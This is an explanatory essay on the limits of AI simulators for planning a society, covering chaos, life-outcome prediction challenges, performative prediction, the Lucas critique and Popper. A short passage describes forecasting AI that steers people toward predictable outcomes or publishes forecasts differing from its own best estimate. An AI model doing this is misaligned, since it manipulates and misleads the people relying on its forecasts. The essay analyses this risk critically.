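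Music Lab does not prove that cultural markets are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Nobody measured whether small differences grew exponentially, and a simpler explanation is that early downloads happened to differ and later participants followed them. Salganik and colleagues argue that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not make the outcomes predictable. They are right about knowledge of the participants as a group, since the groups were statistically alike. But each world contained different people, and a simulator given everyone's tastes and order of arrival might have predicted each chart. The researchers do, however, expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also play a part.

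### How well anyone can predict a life

A simulator that follows individuals also has to predict what happens to them over the years. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the largest early test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had collected 12,942 variables about each family between the child's birth and ninth birthday, from interviews, tests and home visits.

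The 160 teams predicted six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They trained their models on the actual outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The score, *R*², is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions.

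*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10% smaller than from predicting the average for everyone (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the teams had mostly found the same limited information.

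Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and conducted 114 interviews to find out what the models had missed. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from failing to work out the correct average for such people. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

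Many of the events that threw off the predictions happened after the data ended. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.06 out of 4 for a girl the researchers call Bella, but she got 1.50. Her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. A boy called Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but got 1.75, because that term he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement and his grades recovered. More detailed data about children under nine would not have revealed either event, and each extra variable makes it harder to learn the average outcome for similar children from a few thousand families.

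Prediction error is "irreducible" only for a particular set of data. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that better data and methods are rapidly eliminating some of the error that researchers treat as fixed. For instance, a simulator updated every month would have included the death of Bella's father and could have revised its forecast.

Later attempts have brought only modest improvements. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. Some outcomes, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53), were much easier to predict. The selected model typically improved on a single-variable model by only 0.01.

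These results might mean only that a few thousand families are too few. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers used records of about six million Dutch residents and a smaller survey to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model using the population records identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it predicted would have one did. Its accuracy barely improved after the first 100,000 people in the training data. The best survey model identified 66%, and 91% of those it predicted would have a child did, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to.

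Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a perfectly informed forecaster could do. They simulated people whose intentions were known and never changed, so the only uncertainty came from chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. On a measure that combines the two percentages, where 1 is perfect, the highest achievable score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94. The best real model scored 0.76. Biological chance therefore explains part of the error, and the rest could come from limited data or methods, or from other kinds of chance.

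Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LifeSentence* that conventional methods may do poorly because they ignore the order of events in a life, so they train a language model on sequences of life events instead. But in the Dutch competition, a fine-tuned language model and another model trained on life sequences both did slightly worse than a conventional method.

None of this shows that human lives are chaotic. Low scores can result from missing data or chance, and neither requires small differences to grow exponentially. Low scores also don't show that a society's averages are unpredictable, since Bella's bad year and another child's good one can cancel out.

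Some unpredictability may be desirable. Being able to tell at birth how rich a child will become would suggest a rigid society. *Rags or Riches* predicts adult outcomes from early circumstances in five wealthy countries and finds that accuracy varies considerably between them, with a maximum *R*² of 0.35. Giving every child a fairer start might make individual lives harder to forecast.

### Whether superintelligence could get around the limit

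Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. A superintelligence could build better instruments and make fewer mistakes, but in a chaotic system each improvement would extend its forecasts only slightly. They think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, no simulator could predict exactly how a society will develop.

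Their argument is strongest for systems that scientists can describe exactly, such as the pinball table. AI Impacts acknowledges that markets are hard to prove chaotic, and that chaos is usually difficult to distinguish from noise in recordings of a whole brain. Markets are further complicated because traders act on any forecast they hear. It therefore remains unknown how much chaos limits predictions about a society.

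Critics reply that if this argument ruled out ambitious planning, it would also rule out things people already do. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, but they grow food and fly aircraft in all seasons by relying on grain stores and sturdy aircraft, which work in many kinds of weather. A capable planner would likewise look for designs whose success does not depend on unpredictable details. Unemployment insurance, one of Popper's own examples, works without anyone knowing who will lose their job.

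Heninger's account of pinball supports this reply. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the disks. A planner might also be able to make the system less chaotic. In the population model, replacing the 4 with 2.8 makes *x* settle at about 0.64 from almost any starting point. Errors then shrink, so a rough measurement is enough. Regulations that stop one bank's failure from spreading to others might similarly make an economy less chaotic.

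The planner still has to know which designs have this property. In the population model, anyone can check by running the equation. For a new kind of society, the planner would have to rely on the simulator to predict whether a design is stable, and a mistake in the rule of change could make a fragile society look robust. Choosing a robust design reduces the need to measure the starting state precisely, but the planner still needs a good theory.

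Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that an advantage in intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and everyone relies on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers scored higher on cognitive tests than chief executives and members of parliament. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are hard to find, and that the data could mean that leaders need other qualities, such as charisma. It also doubts that people with simpler AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence. So even if chaos limits what the best possible planner can foresee, that planner could still be far ahead of any human government.

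### Steering instead of predicting

Another reply is that a planner can correct course and so doesn't need to foresee everything. Suppose an error of 1% doubles every month. Uncorrected, it passes 100% within seven months. If the planner measures the system every month and brings the error back down to 1%, the error never exceeds 2%. Engineers use this kind of feedback to control systems they can't predict far ahead.

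Chaos can even help a planner influence a society, because a small intervention at the right moment can have a large effect. But the planner has to keep measuring and intervening. AI Impacts makes this point about the weather, which people could control only by adjusting their interventions daily. Societies are harder to control because they contain other people who are also trying to influence them.

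The corrections must also come faster than the errors grow. If errors double every month and a law takes a year to amend, the errors grow about 4,000-fold before the law changes. An AI system could react much sooner, but only if it had standing authority to change policy without waiting for a legislature. That authority would make Popper's question of who controls the controller more pressing.

More importantly, correcting course requires the real-world feedback that simulation was supposed to replace. The result is Popper's method of trial and error, with a simulator helping to choose the next trial. People would still suffer from each mistake until someone corrected it, and the method would be little help with wholesale changes, which are hard to undo.

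## When people react to the prediction and the plan

Social outcomes can depend on what people believe, or are told, about them, which is called reflexivity. A bank can fail because people heard that it would, whereas a storm follows the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it. Even a simulator with the right people, institutions and starting state could make wrong predictions, because real citizens will hear about the forecast and the plan and may change their behaviour as a result.

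Popper called this influence of forecasts the Oedipus effect, after the Greek legend in which an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. The father abandons him as a baby to prevent this, so Oedipus grows up without knowing his father and later kills him in a quarrel. The effect can also make a prediction false. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper imagined a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believed it would sell on the third day, so prices would drop too early. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never reconciled the effect with the rest of his philosophy of science.

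According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern had gone further in 1928. He argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. He also noticed that the effect depends on the forecaster's reach, with a monopoly forecast influencing people more than several competing ones do.

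### Forecasts that come true after publication

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani gave a more hopeful answer. A private forecast cannot affect the outcome because the public never hears it, so they asked whether a public forecast could still come true once people had reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls, which may attract voters to the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (the underdog effect).

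Suppose a government forecasts that a share *p* of commuters will use a new motorway, and that *f*(*p*) is the share who use it after hearing the forecast. The busier they expect it to be, the more of them stay away:

*f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*.

If the government forecasts that 90% of commuters will use the motorway, only 36% do. The forecast is right only at a fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. Setting *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p* gives 1.6*p* = 0.9, so *p* = 0.5625. If the government announces 56.25%, exactly that share will use the motorway.

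Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that such a forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Because the outcome lies between 0 and 1, *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* is 0 and at most 0 when *p* is 1, so it must equal 0 for some *p* from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

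The proof does not make the right forecast easy to find. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose half the commuters ignore it and act as if the road will be empty. The response becomes 0.9 − 0.3*p*, and the correct forecast rises to about 69%. If the government still announces 56.25%, 73% will come. A simulator would therefore have to predict how much people trust it, and each failed forecast could change that trust.

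The result may also fail in a more realistic economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of many connected markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

A government that does not know *f* could proceed by trial and error, using each result as its next forecast. This works in the motorway example, where each error is 0.6 times the size of the last one and in the opposite direction. Now suppose commuters react more strongly, with *f*(*p*) = 1.3 − 1.5*p*, limited to values between 0 and 1. A correct forecast still exists, at 52%, but each correction makes the error larger.

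| Forecast | Mild response | Steep response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 36% | 55% |
| Third | 68% | 48% |
| Fourth | 49% | 59% |
| Fifth | 61% | 42% |
| Sixth | 54% | 67% |
| Eventually | settles at 56.25% | alternates between 0% and 100% |

A more cautious government could move its forecast only halfway towards each result. With the steep response, its forecasts would go from 50% to 52.5% to 51.9% and settle at 52%. But it would have to know that caution was necessary, and commuters would have to put up with the errors until the forecasts settled.

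If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose all drivers use the motorway when the forecast share of drivers using it is below 50%, and none do when it is 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% will be wrong because everyone will use the motorway, and any forecast of 50% or more will be wrong because nobody will.

Large crowds rarely behave like this, because people have different thresholds and their combined response is smoother. But *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics, including Richard Henshel, think continuity is so unrealistic that the 1954 theorem rarely applies. Institutions can easily create thresholds, such as when school counsellors offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff (Perdomo, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*,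 2025).

Perdomo proves that even with thresholds, a forecaster can be right on average by choosing forecasts at random. In the motorway example, the government could announce 49% on half the days and 50% on the others. The road would be full half the time and empty half the time, so average use would be 50%, almost exactly as forecast. Such forecasts would be useless to a commuter deciding whether to set out, and even less use to a planner, because a country adopts a new constitution only once.

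Many public forecasts are still fairly accurate because people hardly react to them. Suppose 52% of voters would support a party if nobody published a poll, and publishing a forecast of *p* changes that share to 0.52 − 0.02*p*. A forecast of 52% would then be wrong by only about one percentage point. Reflexivity is a serious problem when people care about the forecast and can easily change their behaviour. A plan to redesign their whole society would probably meet both conditions.

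### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they began using predictions to make decisions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its name, describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers it expects to default. The higher rate makes default more likely. Suppose a customer has a 5% chance of defaulting at the low rate and a 20% chance at the high rate, and the bank charges the high rate to anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. Predictions of 5% and 20% would both be correct, because the bank would charge the low rate after the first and the high rate after the second.

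Perdomo and colleagues write *θ* for a model's adjustable settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that arise once somebody uses the model. A model with settings *θ*\* is performatively stable if no other settings give a smaller average error on *D*(*θ*\*). This is equivalent to *f*(*p*) = *p* for a whole predictive model. If developers retrain a stable model on the data that arise from its use, they get the same model back.

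They also prove when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. For error measures that are smooth and have a single bowl-shaped minimum, it always does so if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The steepness of the bowl is *γ*, and the steeper the bowl, the less the best settings move when the data change. *β* measures how strongly a change in the data pulls on those settings. The condition requires people to react weakly enough that each round of retraining needs a smaller adjustment than the last. If the motorway forecaster minimises squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal and the condition becomes *ε* < 1. The mild response, with a slope of 0.6, meets this condition, but the steep one, with a slope of 1.5, does not.

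A stable forecast can also lead to a bad result. The bank's 20% forecast is stable, but a different forecast would have prevented many defaults. In an extreme case from Perdomo's 2025 paper, the real chance of an event is one percentage point higher than any forecast up to 50%, and one point lower than any forecast above 50%. A forecaster who wants to be right on average has to publish forecasts very close to 50%, which leaves the event about as uncertain as a coin toss. Publishing 0% would be slightly wrong, but it would reduce the real chance to 1% and the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.01.

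Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a forecaster can predict well either by learning how people already behave or by steering them into behaviour that is easier to predict. An AI system rewarded for accuracy might do either. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes how a system scores better by making the outcome more predictable, and may therefore publish a forecast that differs from its own best estimate. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine a training method that ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome when it adjusts the system. This removes the reward for steering, but the resulting forecast could still be self-fulfilling and harmful.

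Sometimes the purpose of a forecast is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors, who predict illness in order to prevent it. If a simulator predicts a famine and the government responds by sending grain, the forecast should turn out wrong. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) explains that developers can choose a scoring rule that rewards good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. Developers who use such a rule have to decide which outcomes are good.

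As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, developers with a good simulation of people's reactions can retrain a model as many times as they like before anyone uses it. Without a simulation, they have to release each version and wait for people to react. Traffic may settle within hours, but loan applicants can take years to learn how a model treats them. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when people adapt slowly and the only data come from real life.

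They also know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responded to a series of different models. Researchers have instead tested their methods on invented data, or on real data with an invented response added. The theory can identify the conditions under which retraining works, but a planner would still need evidence about how a real society responds.

A pilot scheme could provide some of that evidence, but its participants may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), by Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, describes a worst case in which people in San Francisco test a navigation app and follow its predictions, while drivers in the wider Bay Area do the opposite. The app would look most accurate during the test, then fail in the wider area.

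Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with German employment records. Job centres often give training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, which changes the outcomes that a model later learns from. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had at least one change in their records within 14 days. The researchers calculated that a retrained model's average error in the population could exceed its error in the sample by at most about 0.3, on a scale where guessing 50% for everyone scores 0.69. The changes accounted for 0.29 of that limit and the sample size for 0.01. The limit is loose because the researchers assumed very little about how people react, so the actual difference could be much smaller. But collecting more data would barely reduce the limit if the same share of people's records kept changing.

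### The Lucas critique

People's reactions to a policy can make a simulator's forecast wrong even if they never see the forecast. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that economists could not safely use patterns from past data to compare new policies. Those patterns depend on what people did under the old policy, and a new policy gives them reasons to act differently.

The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that British wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists took such patterns to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that this would work only until people came to expect the inflation.

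A simple version of their argument is

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has been around 2% for years, everyone expects it to stay there, and unemployment is 6%. If inflation unexpectedly rises to 6%, employers can charge higher prices while wages lag behind, so they hire more people and unemployment falls to 4%. A statistician looking at such episodes would conclude that four extra points of inflation reduce unemployment by two points. The government then makes 6% inflation its permanent policy. Workers soon expect it and demand higher wages, so unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays higher than before.

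In the United States, unemployment and inflation did rise together in the 1970s. Unemployment went from 4.5% in 1965 to 8.5% in 1975, and inflation went from below 2% to about 9%. The jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 was partly responsible, so changed expectations do not explain the whole rise. But a model fitted only to the earlier data would have predicted the later period poorly.

Lucas and his followers responded to the problem by building models from motives they expected to survive a change of policy, such as people's preferences for income and leisure. The people in these models work out the best response to each new set of rules. Most of the models assume rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts agree on average with the model's own. This makes every forecast in the model a kind of fixed point. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, John Muth built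 on the 1954 proofs when he proposed rational expectations in 1961, although Modigliani and Simon both disliked where the idea led.

The reply has limits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to long-standing criticism of models that use one perfectly rational person to represent a whole population. In machine learning, such models can predict sudden, unrealistic jumps in behaviour, and their stable solutions can vanish if even a small fraction of people do not act strategically. People also need time to work out new rules, and may suffer greatly while they learn.

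People's motives may also change, especially under a plan for a whole new society. People's willingness to work without close supervision or to trust strangers depends partly on the institutions they grew up with. A planner who treats these traits as fixed could repeat the mistake Lucas identified, but with motives instead of behavior.

Simulated people based on language models offer another possible reply. Unlike a statistical model that can only repeat past patterns, they can reason about how to act under new rules that a builder describes to them. But Park and colleagues' copies did badly at economic games and tended to reason too well. They may find loopholes that real people would miss, or overlook others that people would discover by talking to one another.

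### Gaming, resisting and obeying

A society design usually contains measures, such as a test score that decides who gets a place at university. Once a measure matters, people have a reason to change it without changing what it was supposed to indicate. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family who learn that a model uses the number of books at home to predict students' success. The family buys books, and the model then predicts greater success whether or not anyone reads them.

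Economists and computer scientists model this behaviour as a choice. A person picks the new measurement *x*′ that maximises

benefit of *x*′ − cost of moving from *x* to *x*′.

Suppose that anyone who scores at least 60 for "civic participation" receives £500, and that raising a score by *d* points through token activities takes effort equivalent to £5*d*². Gaining up to ten points is worthwhile, since 5 × 10² = 500, so everyone who would have scored above 50 will reach 60. The planner could respond by raising the threshold to 70, but then people who already scored 60 honestly would have to do token activities to get the same payment. Simulated citizens would reveal this problem only if they were as inventive as real ones.

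People could game the simulator before the plan exists. If interviewees knew that simulated copies of them, like those Park and colleagues built, would help decide tax rates, a rich participant could threaten to emigrate and a poor one could exaggerate hardship. Their copies would then repeat these claims. Purchase records are harder to fake, but people who knew the stakes could also change what they bought.

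A forecast about a conflict may fail because it gives both sides new information. Suppose a simulator predicts that a union will strike for two weeks and then accept a 3% pay rise. If the employer hears this, it has less reason to offer 4% at the start. If the union hears it too, its members can save enough money to strike for a month. The planner could add the leaked forecast to the simulation and run it again, but the two sides might hear the second forecast as well. The planner would have to find a result that neither side wanted to change after learning about it.

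Some people may go along with the plan because the forecast makes it look inevitable. If the government announces that a new constitution has a 95% chance of succeeding, its opponents may decide that resistance is pointless. The constitution then survives, partly because of the announcement. Palacio-Vera notes that expectations can confirm a false prediction or defeat a correct one, so neither success nor failure would be clear evidence of how good the simulator is.

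A planner can try to choose rules that leave little to gain from strategic behaviour. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Such rules reduce the need to predict how people will game them, but they don't exist for every decision. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, every voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets voters gain by misstating their preferences. A new society would have to hold some votes of this kind.

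### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one correct public forecast, but there may be several. Suppose a plan relies on a voluntary mutual insurance fund, which is worth joining only if many others join. If people expect a share *p* to join, the share who do is

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all come true, but the 50% forecast is fragile. If people expect 40% to join, only 35% do. If the government publishes that figure as the next forecast, 28% join, and the fund eventually collapses. If people instead start by expecting 60%, membership rises to 65%, then 72%, and eventually everyone joins.

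Whoever publishes the first forecast therefore chooses which of two outcomes occurs. Supporters of the fund could announce that everyone will join, or opponents could announce that nobody will, and either forecast would prove accurate. Comparing the forecast with the result would not reveal that the forecaster had chosen the outcome. To reveal this, the simulator's owner would have to publish all the possible outcomes and the announcements that lead to each.

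Palacio-Vera explains the difference between the motorway and the fund by distinguishing two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When nearly everyone is a tracker and people fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true because people act on it, even if no correct private forecast was possible.

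Competition between forecasters may limit this power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour through its predictions or other algorithmic decisions. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most, and two companies offering identical services have none, because users can leave either one. By this reasoning, several independent simulators would be safer for a country than a single official one. But if rival simulators gave conflicting forecasts about the insurance fund, people might not know what to expect from one another, and a useful scheme could fail.

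### Keeping the simulation secret

A government could avoid the Oedipus effect by keeping its forecast secret. It would then need only a correct private forecast, which Grunberg and Modigliani considered the main difficulty anyway. Secrecy would stop drivers from avoiding a motorway because of an official traffic forecast, and it would make the simulator harder to game.

But the government cannot hide the plan, because people have to live under it. A bank's customers react to the interest rate even if the bank never reveals their predicted risk. They can also work out roughly what the bank rewards by comparing their treatment with other people's. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research on this situation, in which people estimate a hidden model from a limited number of its decisions. Keeping the prediction secret therefore does little to address the Lucas critique, which concerns reactions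 to policies rather than to forecasts.

A government also could not use a secret forecast to coordinate people. The insurance fund needs members to believe that others will join, so somebody has to tell them. A government could keep its real forecast private and announce a different one. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster who knew exactly how far people believed public predictions could publish a false forecast while privately making a correct one. A simulator that predicted people's trust more accurately would therefore be more useful for deceiving them.

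Secrecy would also remove a check on errors. A nurse who read that the simulated hospitals ran smoothly with half the usual night staff could explain why real ones would not. If only the planners saw that assumption, they might not discover the mistake until patients suffered. Popper's objection to silencing complaints applies here too, because citizens cannot complain about a forecast they have never seen. (Whether they should have to consent to being governed this way is a further issue.)

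The government would also have to keep the simulation secret for a long time. If 1,000 people knew about it and each had a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, the secret would have a 37% chance of lasting one year and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten. Rebuilding a society would take much longer than ten years. After a leak, citizens would react both to the forecast and to the government's concealment of it. A simulation that assumed secrecy would have predicted neither reaction.

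The government could instead publish a draft of the plan with its forecast, observe how people respond and run the simulation again. Each round would provide real evidence about trust, opposition and attempts to find loopholes. But people would be reacting to an announcement, and they might behave differently once they had to live under the new rules.

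## Knowledge that does not exist until people act

People living under new rules will also learn things that nobody knew when the planners ran their simulation. Someone may invent a cheap battery or a better way to run a school, and the society will then develop differently. Popper thought that this made the course of history impossible to predict. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument as Popper gave it in 1957, in the preface to the book version of *The Poverty of Historicism*:

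1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, Popper's name for the search for laws that reveal the future of societies, fails in its main aim.

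The first two steps are the premises. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation because he could not foresee later advances in farming and birth control. Popper defended the second premise by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would already know it.

Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. A society simulator makes such predictions, but its forecasts over several decades also depend on nobody discovering anything important that it left out. A pension system that works in every run could go bankrupt if a new drug added ten years to people's lives. The planner could add such a drug to some runs, but only after somebody had thought of it.

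Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but this does not prove that any such knowledge exists. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers they don't know. The objection defeats Popper's claim that his argument is purely logical, but it does little to help a planner, because past discoveries have surprised people so often that more surprises are very likely.

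People can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. Early in the twentieth century, some predicted television without knowing how to build it. A planner at that time could have allowed for television, but its effect on politics depended on details such as the price of a set and who controlled the stations.

### An AI that makes the discoveries first

An AI that made discoveries much faster than people would strengthen the first premise, because more new knowledge would arrive while the plan was under way. A government could weaken the premise only by keeping new knowledge out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that long-range forecasts work only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary and recurrent", such as the solar system. Banning research and foreign contact would make a modern society more like that, and so easier to predict, but its citizens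 would go without new medicines. Sparta, which Popper described as an "arrested tribalism", limited contact with foreigners and contributed nothing significant to the arts and sciences.

The second premise is more complicated. Suppose simulated scientists find a cure for malaria in the simulated year 2045, and the cure really works. The AI then knows the cure today, so it is no longer future knowledge. Popper's premise is still true, but the planner is better off and can rerun the simulation with the cure available from the start.

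How far ahead the planner can see depends on how fast its AI does research compared with everyone else. Suppose the AI can do 20 years of human research in one year. If people do all the research in the real society, a year of simulation could reveal the next 20 years of discoveries. But if the society also uses the AI, discoveries will arrive 20 times as fast, and the planner's AI will need 20 years to find what the society will discover in the next 20 years. The planner could get ahead by giving its own AI more computing power than anyone else's. To stay ahead, the planner would have to withhold what its AI found, including cures.

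Simulated research can make only some kinds of discoveries. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) separates questions that need better reasoning from those that need missing data or more computation.

| What the discovery requires | Example | Could simulated researchers make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from known facts | A mathematical proof | Yes, and the proof would be as good as any other |
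| A long calculation from known laws | The strength of a new alloy | Sometimes, with enough computing power |
| A measurement nobody has made | Whether there is lithium under a certain mountain | No |
| People's experience of something new | Whether children thrive in a new kind of household | Only if the simulated people react as real ones would |

A simulator has to produce a result for every experiment. When it doesn't contain a fact that the result depends on, the result is a guess, which a planner may mistake for a discovery. For example, simulated geologists might find lithium under a mountain that has none.

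An AI could fill many of these gaps by doing real experiments, perhaps much faster than people can, but some facts take time to appear. rfarell points out that a drug's effect depends on how a whole body behaves over a long period, so researchers usually have to run a trial and wait. Social experiments can take even longer, because children raised under a new system need decades to grow up and raise children of their own.

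### A predictor that has to predict itself

Popper's second argument that some knowledge is unpredictable, first published in 1950, was that no predictor can fully predict its own future states. In a passage of the 1957 preface, quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he applied this to every predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine".

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) identifies three arguments in the 1950 paper. Two of them are, in essence, that a machine cannot fully describe its own act of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself. *Undecidability everywhere?* explains the resulting regress. To predict itself completely, a machine has to predict itself making the prediction, predict itself predicting that, and so on. Popper named the regress after Tristram Shandy,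 the hero of a novel who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it.

For example, suppose a computer will be running all year and has to predict in January what it will have calculated by December. Without a shortcut, it would have to do a year's worth of steps in a month, but it can do only a month's worth.

Popper's remaining argument used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this kind about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the computer's builders could make it return an error message to all such questions, and the computer could easily predict that response.

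A later proof, in Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, avoids this difficulty. It shows that no physical computer can be guaranteed to predict every outside system correctly before the event. This holds even for an infinitely fast computer and without chaos, as long as another equally powerful computer could exist. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves that no computer is predictable to itself. The idea is similar to asking a computer, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both "yes" and "no" are wrong. These proofs show that every predictor must fail somewhere, but they don't show that it will fail often or on anything a planner cares about.

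Self-prediction matters if the AI planner will help run the society it designs. If it drafts laws and sets budgets, its decisions will be a large part of that society's history. The simulation then has to contain a copy of the AI, which will run simulations of its own before each decision.

A government could avoid the problem by switching the AI off once the plan was ready, but it would then lose the AI's help in correcting mistakes. It could also bind the AI to simple rules, such as raising benefits each year in line with prices, so that people could predict what the AI would do without simulating all of it.

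Alternatively, a second computer could predict the first. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that paradoxes of self-reference cannot stop one agent from predicting another, as long as the agent being predicted does not learn the prediction in advance. But the planning AI would use the forecast to make better decisions, and reading it might change what the AI decides. An article from the University at Buffalo adds that a planning AI would have to model all the other AIs in the economy, including their models of one another.

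Rummens and Cuypers explain why a predictor inside the universe can be wrong even if the laws of nature determine everything. Those laws determine both the prediction and the event, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. An observer outside the universe, by contrast, can copy down what will happen. Takács goes further and concludes that determinism contradicts itself. That seems too strong, because the outside observer could still predict everything.

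A planner's best reply is that an approximate forecast may be enough. Rummens and Cuypers note that astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit. Similarly, a planning AI's calculations have almost no effect on earthquakes, but they do affect its own budget for 2050. Even then, the AI may know something useful about its future decisions. If its task is to place hospitals where journeys are shortest, it can expect short journeys without knowing where the hospitals will be. This works only if its goals stay the same and it remains good at the task.

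### Hayek and the knowledge of time and place

Popper was thinking mainly of scientific discoveries. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about more ordinary knowledge in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", part of a long dispute about whether socialist planners could run an economy. Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private owners buying and selling machines and materials, there would be no real prices for them, so planners could not compare the costs of different methods. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when there were shortages and lowering them when there were surpluses.

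Hayek answered that no board could have the information it needed. Much of it is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a lorry is returning half empty, and another knows of some surplus stock. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes that such facts often change too quickly for anyone to collect and use them centrally. Prices let people coordinate without collecting these facts. In Hayek's example, retold by Acemoglu (2023), tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so everyone who uses tin cuts back without needing to know what caused the shortage.

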